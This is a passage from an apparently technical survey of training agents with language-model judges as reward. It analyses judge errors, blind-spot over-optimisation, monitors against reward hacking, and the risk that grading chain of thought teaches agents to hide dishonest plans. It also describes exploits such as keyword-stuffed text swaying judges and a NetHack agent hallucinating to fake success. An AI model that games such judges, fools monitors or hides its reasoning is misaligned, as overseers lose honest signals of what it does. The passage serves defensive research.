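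A mathematical argument supports the experiments by treating the judge's reward as an estimate of how much the agent can still earn. The limit on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one holds when the judge underestimates this amount, but may not hold when it overestimates. The argument compares worst cases, so it does not show that false positives are worse than false negatives in every task.

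Whether errors are random or consistent can matter more than their direction. Suppose a judge accepts every success with probability r and every failure with probability f, regardless of what the agent did. Ignoring discounting, a policy with success rate p earns an average reward of

f + (r − f)·p

As long as r is greater than f, the policy with the highest success rate also earns the most reward. Lowering r by ten points narrows the reward gap between success and failure as much as raising f by ten points. A consistent error instead raises or lowers the reward for one particular behaviour relative to the others. How much harm a false positive does also depends on what else determines the reward, which is why EAGER could tolerate a weak answerer.

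Huang and colleagues also trained agents with real models, which scored how similar the agent's behaviour was to an instruction. In Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, they report that such a model had 98% precision on test data, but agents trained with it scored 10.8, compared with 16.8 for agents trained without it. They attribute the lower score to false positives on behaviour missing from the test data.

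That danger is real, but this example is weaker evidence of it than it seems. The researchers found that the fixed instructions in Crafter held agents back. The instructions were a poor guide to survival and did not cover zombie attacks, for example. The reported precision of 98% is also doubtful. With the reported recall of 97%, it would give an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of about 98%. The paper gives 85%, which would fit a precision of about 76%.

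Their remedy, BiMI, gives a single reward when the similarity passes a threshold, and reduces that reward for instructions that the model detects too often. They set the threshold so that about 90% of known successes would pass, which controls recall but does not limit false positives. In a navigation task with an exploration bonus, replacing the original reward with BiMI raised the score from 17.3 to 57.7. The bonus alone scored 55.5, so most of the improvement came from removing the original reward's harm. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI with the bonus scored 0.267, compared with 0.174 for the bonus alone.

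### Agreement between judges

Treating agreement among several models as ground truth reduces labelling, but it works only if the models make different mistakes. If three judges each accept 10% of failures and their errors are independent, all three accept the same failure one time in 1,000, but if they tend to accept the same failures, all three can accept the same 10%.

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and companies sometimes train one model on another's output, so the models are likely to make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that the top judges in OSReward tended to fail on the same attempts. The judges' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. If two judges are each right 89% of the time and accept about half of all attempts, a kappa of 0.71 means both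 are wrong on 3.8% of attempts, compared with 1.2% if their errors were independent.

A majority vote of the best three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. Sun and colleagues also report that at least one judge in the pool was right for 99% of attempts, but on a yes-or-no question, at least one of seven random guesses would also be right about 99% of the time.

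Disagreement between judges is still useful for finding doubtful cases to label by hand. Sun and colleagues kept only attempts with near-unanimous verdicts when they built the training data for OS-Shepherd. This filter removes many uncertain labels but keeps any failure that all the judges accept, so the engineer also needs some ground truth for attempts on which the judges agree.

### Repeating the test as the policy changes

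A judge's error rates depend on the mix of attempts it judges, and training changes that mix. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of successes, 40% of near misses and 0.5% of other failures. At first, the policy succeeds 5% of the time and only 2% of its failures are near misses, so the judge's false positive rate is 1.3% and its precision is 79%. Later, the policy succeeds 30% of the time and half of its failures are near misses. The false positive rate is now 20%, and precision has fallen to 66% even though the policy has improved and the judge is the same. Training can also produce kinds of failure that were not in the original test set.

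The engineer should therefore draw new attempts from the current policy at regular intervals, and whenever the judge's acceptance rate rises suddenly. Rerunning the original test set is also worthwhile if the judge is a commercial model that its provider may update. The new samples must be large enough to reveal a change. In the example, 50 accepted attempts from each stage would include about 39 real successes early on and 33 later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 from each stage, the expected numbers are 157 and 131, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference.

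## Training a policy on the verdicts and what goes wrong

The simplest way to train a policy on a judge's verdicts is to keep the attempts the judge accepts and train the policy to imitate them. The verdicts can also serve as reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm, as Kwon and colleagues did in the Ultimatum Game. This is practical with one verdict per attempt, but agents in a fast simulator can take tens of thousands of steps a second, too many for a large model to judge each one. Engineers therefore often have the judge label a sample and train a small network, the reward model, to predict its labels for the rest.

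### Imitating the steps that a judge approves

Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, combined filtering with a small model. They used ALFWorld's household tasks, the simulated experiments of ScienceWorld, and Touchdown, in which an agent follows written directions through Google Street View images. For Touchdown, a program turned the images into text by matching parts of each picture to phrases from the instructions. The method has four steps:

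1. A policy learns from existing demonstrations, then makes one attempt in each training environment.
2. GPT-4 reads stretches of 20 steps from these attempts and lists the steps that helped with the task.
3. A language model with 770 million parameters learns to predict GPT-4's label for a single step.
4. The policy makes new attempts. The program keeps the steps that the small model labels as helpful and trains the policy to imitate them, along with the original demonstrations.

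The environments, not the judge, decided whether a task was complete. The percentages of completed tasks in test environments were:

| Training data | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.6 | 45.8 | 57.5 |
| Demonstrations and actions chosen by GPT-4 | 56.0 | 39.0 | 58.0 |
| Demonstrations and steps approved by the small model | 64.1 | 47.1 | 59.7 |
| The same, after one round of practice in the test environments | 74.6 | 49.3 | 62.8 |

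GPT-4 generated the same amount of text for the second and third rows, so its text was more useful for judging actions than for choosing them. When it acted alone, it completed only 1% to 3% of the tasks. In the last row, the policy practised in the test environments without any reward or demonstrations from them, and the small model selected which steps the policy would imitate.

Zhong and colleagues tested the small model against GPT-4's labels, so their figures measure how well it copied GPT-4, not how often GPT-4 was right. The small model's F1 score was 93.2 in ALFWorld but only 43.9 in Touchdown. The Touchdown policy improved anyway, perhaps because the demonstrations stayed in the training data and limited the damage from bad labels.

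### A small network that copies the judge

Pouplin, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy of LLMs & RL Unlocks Offline Learning*, started from 800,000 recorded steps in nine-room BabyAI worlds, with no goals or rewards. They had 500 training goals and about 200,000 states to label for each, so labeling every pair with a language model would have taken about 100 million queries. Instead, the language model labeled up to 5,000 states per goal, and a small network trained on those labels handled the rest. They then used a standard algorithm to work out the best actions for each goal and trained a language model with eight billion parameters to reproduce them. Its success rate rose from 17% to 65% on the training goals and reached 45% on new goals in new worlds.

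False positives would have produced wrong action sequences, while false negatives only reduced the amount of data. Pouplin and colleagues therefore set each network's threshold to give at least 95% precision. Measured against BabyAI's own rewards, the results for five of the goals, in per cent, were:

| Goal | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the tile (5, 6) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
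| Open a door | 85 | 95 | 85 |
| Go to a box | 89 | 96 | 38 |
| Put a box next to a blue ball | 100 | 100 | 25 |
| Go to the red door | 94 | 100 | 0.2 |

The paper's main text describes this as "near 100% accuracy", but accuracy means little when few states satisfy the goal. The network for the red door recognised about one success in 500. Pouplin and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the small networks. However, they describe the supporting figures as comparisons with a language model's labels, and such comparisons can't show whether the labels were right.

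The final policy never succeeded at "put X next to Y" instructions. Low recall may have contributed, but it cannot be the only reason, because a different network trained on the same data succeeded at up to 7% of them.

### Labelling messages in NetHack

NetHack, the dungeon game from an earlier section, prints a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, had the language model Llama 2 choose the better of two messages, over many pairs, and trained a reward model on its choices. The reward for a message is

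r_int = 1[r ≥ ε] · r / N^β

where r is the reward model's score, ε a threshold below which the agent gets nothing, and N the number of times the message has appeared in the current attempt. Dividing by a power of N stops the agent from opening the same door over and over. An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself.

Motif needs a varied set of messages before training starts. Klissarov and colleagues collected theirs from agents trained for a billion steps on the game score, a reward that many tasks don't have. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with ONI, a system that labels messages while the agents play. The agents take about 30,000 steps a second, and a language model on a separate machine labels the newest messages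 as fast as it can. Over two billion steps, it labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of the observations.

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of using the labels. The first stores each message in a table as helpful or unhelpful, and gives no reward for messages missing from it. The second trains a classifier on the same labels, and the third learns from preferences, as Motif does. The classifier matched Motif on three of four tasks and did somewhat worse on the fourth. The table did almost as well, and learning from preferences did not clearly improve on the classifier.

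With only 1% of the labels, the table's performance collapsed but the classifier's hardly changed. Using four processors for labelling instead of one produced many more labels but did not significantly improve performance. The extra labels probably did not help because the same messages keep appearing early in NetHack, so a few labels cover most of them. A robot's camera rarely produces the same image twice, so a table of labels would be useless for a robot, and a classifier would probably need more examples.

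### How a policy finds a blind spot

In many of these experiments, demonstrations, a fixed set of recordings, or the game's own reward helped keep the policy close to the task, as well as the judge. Some of the NetHack agents made progress in the game with only the reward learned from the judge. But when a policy is free to search for whatever the judge accepts, even a judge that did well before training can fail.

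Suppose an agent that tries to complete the task succeeds 40% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 5% of ordinary failures. These attempts earn an average reward of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.39. If the agent instead holds the ball in front of the box, it never completes the task, but the ball and box overlap in the camera image and the judge accepts the attempt 70% of the time, giving an average reward of 0.70.

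A test before training would barely reveal the problem. If 1 in 100 failed trajectories in the test falls in the judge's blind spot, the blind spot adds only 0.7 percentage points to the measured false positive rate. In a test with 300 failed trajectories, the judge would wrongly accept about 17, only two of them from the blind spot.

The program then trains the policy by repeated filtering. At the start, 80% of the agent's attempts are aimless, 19% are honest and 1% use the blind spot. After each round, the program keeps the attempts that the judge accepts, and the next policy reproduces their mix of behaviour. For simplicity, the honest attempts do not become more skilful.

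| Filtering rounds | Attempts in the blind spot | Accepted by the judge | True successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 12% | 8% |
| 1 | 6% | 30% | 24% |
| 2 | 14% | 41% | 32% |
| 4 | 35% | 50% | 26% |
| 6 | 64% | 59% | 14% |
| 8 | 85% | 65% | 6% |

The judged success rate rises in every round, while the true rate peaks early and ends below its starting value. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern, called over-optimisation, when they trained models against a learned reward model. A better agent could escape it, because honest behaviour with success rate p earns an average reward of 0.05 + 0.85p, which exceeds the reward for exploiting the blind spot once p is above 76%. Here the policy stops making honest attempts long before it reaches that success rate.

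*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the problem with a short formula for the judge's score:

J = r_true + B + ε

Here r_true is the true reward, B is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and ε is random noise. The noise averages out over many attempts, but B doesn't, and reward hacking happens when training raises B instead of the true reward. In the example, B averages −0.01 on honest attempts, which make up most of the test, and 0.70 in the blind spot, where the behaviour that training selects lies.

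The policy also has to come across the blind spot, because filtering can't make an exploit more common if none of the policy's attempts used it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) aims to predict, before training starts, which weaknesses of language-model judges a policy will exploit.

A judge can also pass its test because an engineer tuned it to pass. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the researchers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 cases until the judge agreed with human labels on 80% of them. With the same prompt, it agreed on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 54 included the original 15, agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%.

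### Limiting the change and stopping early

One defence against over-optimisation is to keep the policy close to its starting point. Many training methods subtract a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's choices have moved from those of the original policy. If π₀(b) is the original share of a behaviour b and r(b) its average reward, the best policy under the penalty chooses b with probability

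π(b) ∝ π₀(b) · exp( r(b) / β )

For the agent in the example, three values of β give:

| β | Honest attempts | Attempts in the blind spot | True successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% | 6% | 16% |
| 0.15 | 54% | 22% | 22% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 1% |

If the penalty is too weak, the policy learns mainly to exploit the judge's blind spot. A stronger penalty slows this, but it also slows useful learning. The engineer needs true labels to find a good value in between, and even a well-chosen penalty doesn't correct the blind spot.

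With true labels, the engineer can also stop training in time. The acceptance rate only rises, so it can't be used to detect the decline. If a person checks 50 accepted attempts after each round of filtering, about 37 will be real successes after the first round, 35 after the second and 23 after the fourth. The engineer can then go back to the policy from round two. With smaller samples, the engineer would notice the fall later or miss it. Stopping also means giving up any improvement that a better judge would have allowed.

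### Misread observations

A judge that misreads certain images will give the wrong reward whenever the policy produces them. For example, the judge that Liu and colleagues used failed to recognize a completed faucet task in most images where the robot's arm was in an unusual position. Such errors discourage the robot from solutions that end in those positions, even if they work. A judge can also reward trajectories that don't match the instruction. When Huang and colleagues deliberately mismatched trajectories and instructions, the vision-language reward models they tested still gave many of the pairs high scores.

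Using a better model as the judge can help. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-4.1, the robots still learned the faucet tasks well but did worse at assembling parts and sliding a plate.

The other remedy is to collect attempts from the current policy, correct their labels and retrain the reward model. ONI does part of this automatically, because it keeps labelling the agent's current behaviour. It matches Motif on most tasks, which shows that a reward model can learn from the policy's own attempts during training. But the same language model supplies all the labels, so this fills gaps in what the small network has learned without correcting the language model's own labelling errors. To correct those, the engineer needs labels from the environment's state or from a person. The engineer also needs to test the new reward model, because the policy may start exploiting a different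 weakness.

### Attempts that look finished

A judge may interpret every frame correctly and still reward an attempt that only resembles a success. A similar problem arises when the agent's goal is recognisable but unachieved. Liu and colleagues compared the rewards for three attempts at the same task: one in which the robot moved very differently from an expert, one that succeeded, and one that failed although the arm moved almost exactly as in the success. Their bonus for moving like an expert was low for the first attempt but could not distinguish the other two, whereas the judge's verdict on whether the object was in the right state did.

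They also trained a real robot arm to close a drawer, pick up an apple and stack a cube, with a person stepping in when necessary. With their method, the person intervened less often as the robot's success rate rose. Interventions stayed frequent when the reward came from RoboReward, the trained judge that confused near misses with successes. Because a person helped in both cases, the experiment doesn't show that the verdicts alone would have been enough to train the robot.

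The most reliable remedy is to keep a true final reward. If a sensor or a program can check the result, the judge only has to guide the agent towards it. Policy-invariant shaping can keep that guidance from changing which policy is best.

When true checks take too many resources to run on every attempt, the program can audit a random sample during training. But if the only penalty for a false positive is losing its reward, the program has to audit a lot of attempts. If it checks a share q of accepted attempts, the expected reward is 0.70(1 − q) for attempts that exploit the blind spot and 0.36 + 0.03(1 − q) for honest attempts. Honest attempts get the higher reward only when q is above 46%.

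A larger correction needs fewer checks. Suppose the program audits a random share q of all attempts and adds

(true result − verdict) / q

to the reward of each audited one, with results and verdicts coded as 1 or 0. The average reward of any behaviour then equals its true success rate, however biased the judge is. With q at 10%, an audited false positive receives 1 − 10 = −9. Such rare, large penalties make the reward noisy, so learning takes more attempts. The correction also depends on the audits being right, and a person who sees the same misleading camera image as the judge may make the same mistake.

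### Text that sways the judge

An agent that writes can raise its score by changing only its wording. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a program that revised an agent's prompt to get better scores from a judge. The judge heavily weighted certain keywords, and the program rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of them. The scores rose, although the passage added nothing. Reinforcement learning can find the same trick by trial and error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists biases towards long answers, flattery, and statements that the work is correct, among others.

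Agents with access to files and tools have also gone beyond persuasion and gone after the scorer or its answers directly.

The engineer can remove the agent's claims from the record so that the judge evaluates only the actions and their results. This is not possible when the text is the product, such as a report or a reply to a customer.

A second judge, kept out of training, can detect the problem in those cases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a procedure for language models that learn from rubrics, in which the current policy answers a set of test questions unlike those in training every 20 training steps. Both the judge that supplies the reward and a stronger model from a different family grade the answers. The researchers track the second judge's score, the gap between the two scores, and the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but the second judge rejects.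 They also track the reward on the training tasks, because a supposed remedy could narrow the gap merely by slowing learning.

The warning sign is a widening gap between the two judges' scores. *Rubric Dropout* argues that a fixed bias in either judge cannot cause this, since it shifts the whole curve by a constant. That is true if a judge is always five points too generous, but the effect of a bias towards long answers grows as the policy's answers get longer. If both judges favour length, their scores rise together and the gap stays small. The paper acknowledges that the second judge "is not ground truth", and in tests by Sun and colleagues, the strongest judges of computer-use agents tended to make the same mistakes. An engineer who repeatedly picks the policy that the second judge scores highest also starts to optimise against that judge.

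Another safeguard is a monitor, a model that looks for manipulation instead of success. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the monitor's prompt describes how the evaluator works and lists ways to manipulate it, and the monitor gives a score from 0 to 10. The researchers set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest outputs in a validation set. Most flags would be false early in training, when exploits are rare. If 1% of attempts exploit the judge and the monitor catches 80% of those, it flags about six honest attempts for every exploit it catches. Taking reward away from flagged attempts also trains the policy to avoid detection, which it can do by behaving honestly or by finding an exploit that the monitor misses.

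### Should the judge read the agent's reasoning?

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. The chain of thought can contain evidence missing from the actions, such as a plan to satisfy the checker without doing the task. A judge that reads it might withhold reward from an attempt whose actions look fine.

The argument against letting the judge read the agent's reasoning is that training changes whatever affects the reward. If the judge penalises openly dishonest plans, the agent can get a higher reward by dropping the plan or by no longer writing it down. If it only stops writing the plan down, the bad behaviour continues and the reasoning becomes useless as evidence. The agent can also use its reasoning to sway the judge, if the judge is impressed by confident reasoning.

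OpenAI found that graders, the language models that score transcripts, had been able to read the agents' reasoning during part of the training of some recent models. It presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, after discussions with OpenAI staff. This is some reassurance that limited accidental grading need not ruin the reasoning as evidence. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a judge grades reasoning on purpose throughout training.

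In tests by Sun and colleagues, judges of computer-use agents were almost as accurate without the agents' thoughts, so the judge would lose little by not reading the agent's reasoning. It is sensible to base the reward on actions and results, and to have a separate monitor read the reasoning without affecting the reward. If the monitor finds a problem, the engineer can repair the judge or the environment. Some selection pressure remains, because an engineer who keeps discarding policies that the monitor flags will eventually be left with one that it doesn't flag.

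### A judge trained on its own verdicts

Training a judge on new attempts it has just labelled takes no human work, but it tends to make the judge more confident in the verdicts it already gives, right or wrong. If the judge from the blind-spot example learns to give each kind of attempt the verdict it most often gave that kind before, it will accept all successes, no ordinary failures, and every attempt in the blind spot.

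The judge would seem much better on the original test, with its false positive rate falling from about 5.7% to 1% and its recall rising from 90% to 100%. But exploiting the blind spot would now earn 1, the highest reward possible, compared with 0.40 for honest attempts. Before the change, an agent that succeeded more than 76% of the time would have earned more by being honest, but now even an agent that always succeeded would only earn as much as one that exploited the blind spot.

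SELU's correction has the same weakness. It re-examined only rejections, so false acceptances went straight into the critic's training data. Dash and colleagues also saw scores fall when one network was both policy and judge.

The remedy is to retrain the judge only on labels from an independent source, including both attempts it accepted and attempts it rejected. The engineer should also keep a frozen copy of the original judge. If the success rate rises according to the new judge but not the old one, the new judge may be more lenient, or it may recognise successes that the old one missed. Telling these apart requires ground truth, so the frozen copy reduces the number of attempts to check, but some must still be checked.

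### Rewards that combine badly

Programs often add a judge's reward to another reward, and the result depends on the relative size of the two. Liu and colleagues multiplied their judge's verdict by a weight and added it to a bonus for moving like an expert. With a weight of 1, the bonus outweighed the verdict, and the robot did poorly at opening a faucet and was slow to learn to slide a plate. A weight of 50 worked well for the faucet but made training on the plate unstable. A weight of 10 worked for both tasks.

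Combining two rewards can also produce behaviour that neither would produce alone. Klissarov and colleagues found an example in NetHack's oracle task, where the agent earns a reward of 50 for finding a character called the Oracle, who lives below the fifth level of the dungeon. No earlier method had made real progress on the task without human demonstrations. When the researchers added Motif's reward to the game's, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time.

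But the agent almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. It survives, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse, and starts to hallucinate.
3. It finds another monster and stays beside it without attacking. While the agent hallucinates, monsters take on the appearance of other characters.
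4. If the monster happens to look like the Oracle, the environment declares the task complete.

The error was in the environment's own check, which only tested whether a character nearby looked like the Oracle. The language model was not at fault, since its preferences taught the agent to survive and fight, which are sensible skills in NetHack. An agent trained on the game's reward alone never discovered the flaw because it lacked the skills to get that far. Klissarov and colleagues call this effect "misalignment by composition". Keeping a true final reward therefore does not fully prevent such failures, because a hand-written check can also be flawed.

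The outcome depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a prompt worded slightly differently but with nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The two prompts led to similar results on the main NetHack task of scoring points, so a test on that task would not have revealed the difference.

Klissarov and colleagues also corrected the check so that success during a hallucination did not count. The agent still performed well, though its success rate was lower. Zheng and colleagues kept the oracle task in their tests of ONI but noted that agents can solve it by reward hacking. Their results on this task therefore measure how well agents earn the reward, not necessarily whether they found the Oracle.

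The agent's success rate did not reveal the trick, but its dungeon level did, because the real Oracle never appears on the first level. An engineer can record a few such measures of behaviour that are not part of the reward, and compare them between agents trained on each reward separately and one trained on both. This only catches exploits that affect the recorded measures, so it is also worth watching some of the highest-scoring attempts from start to finish.
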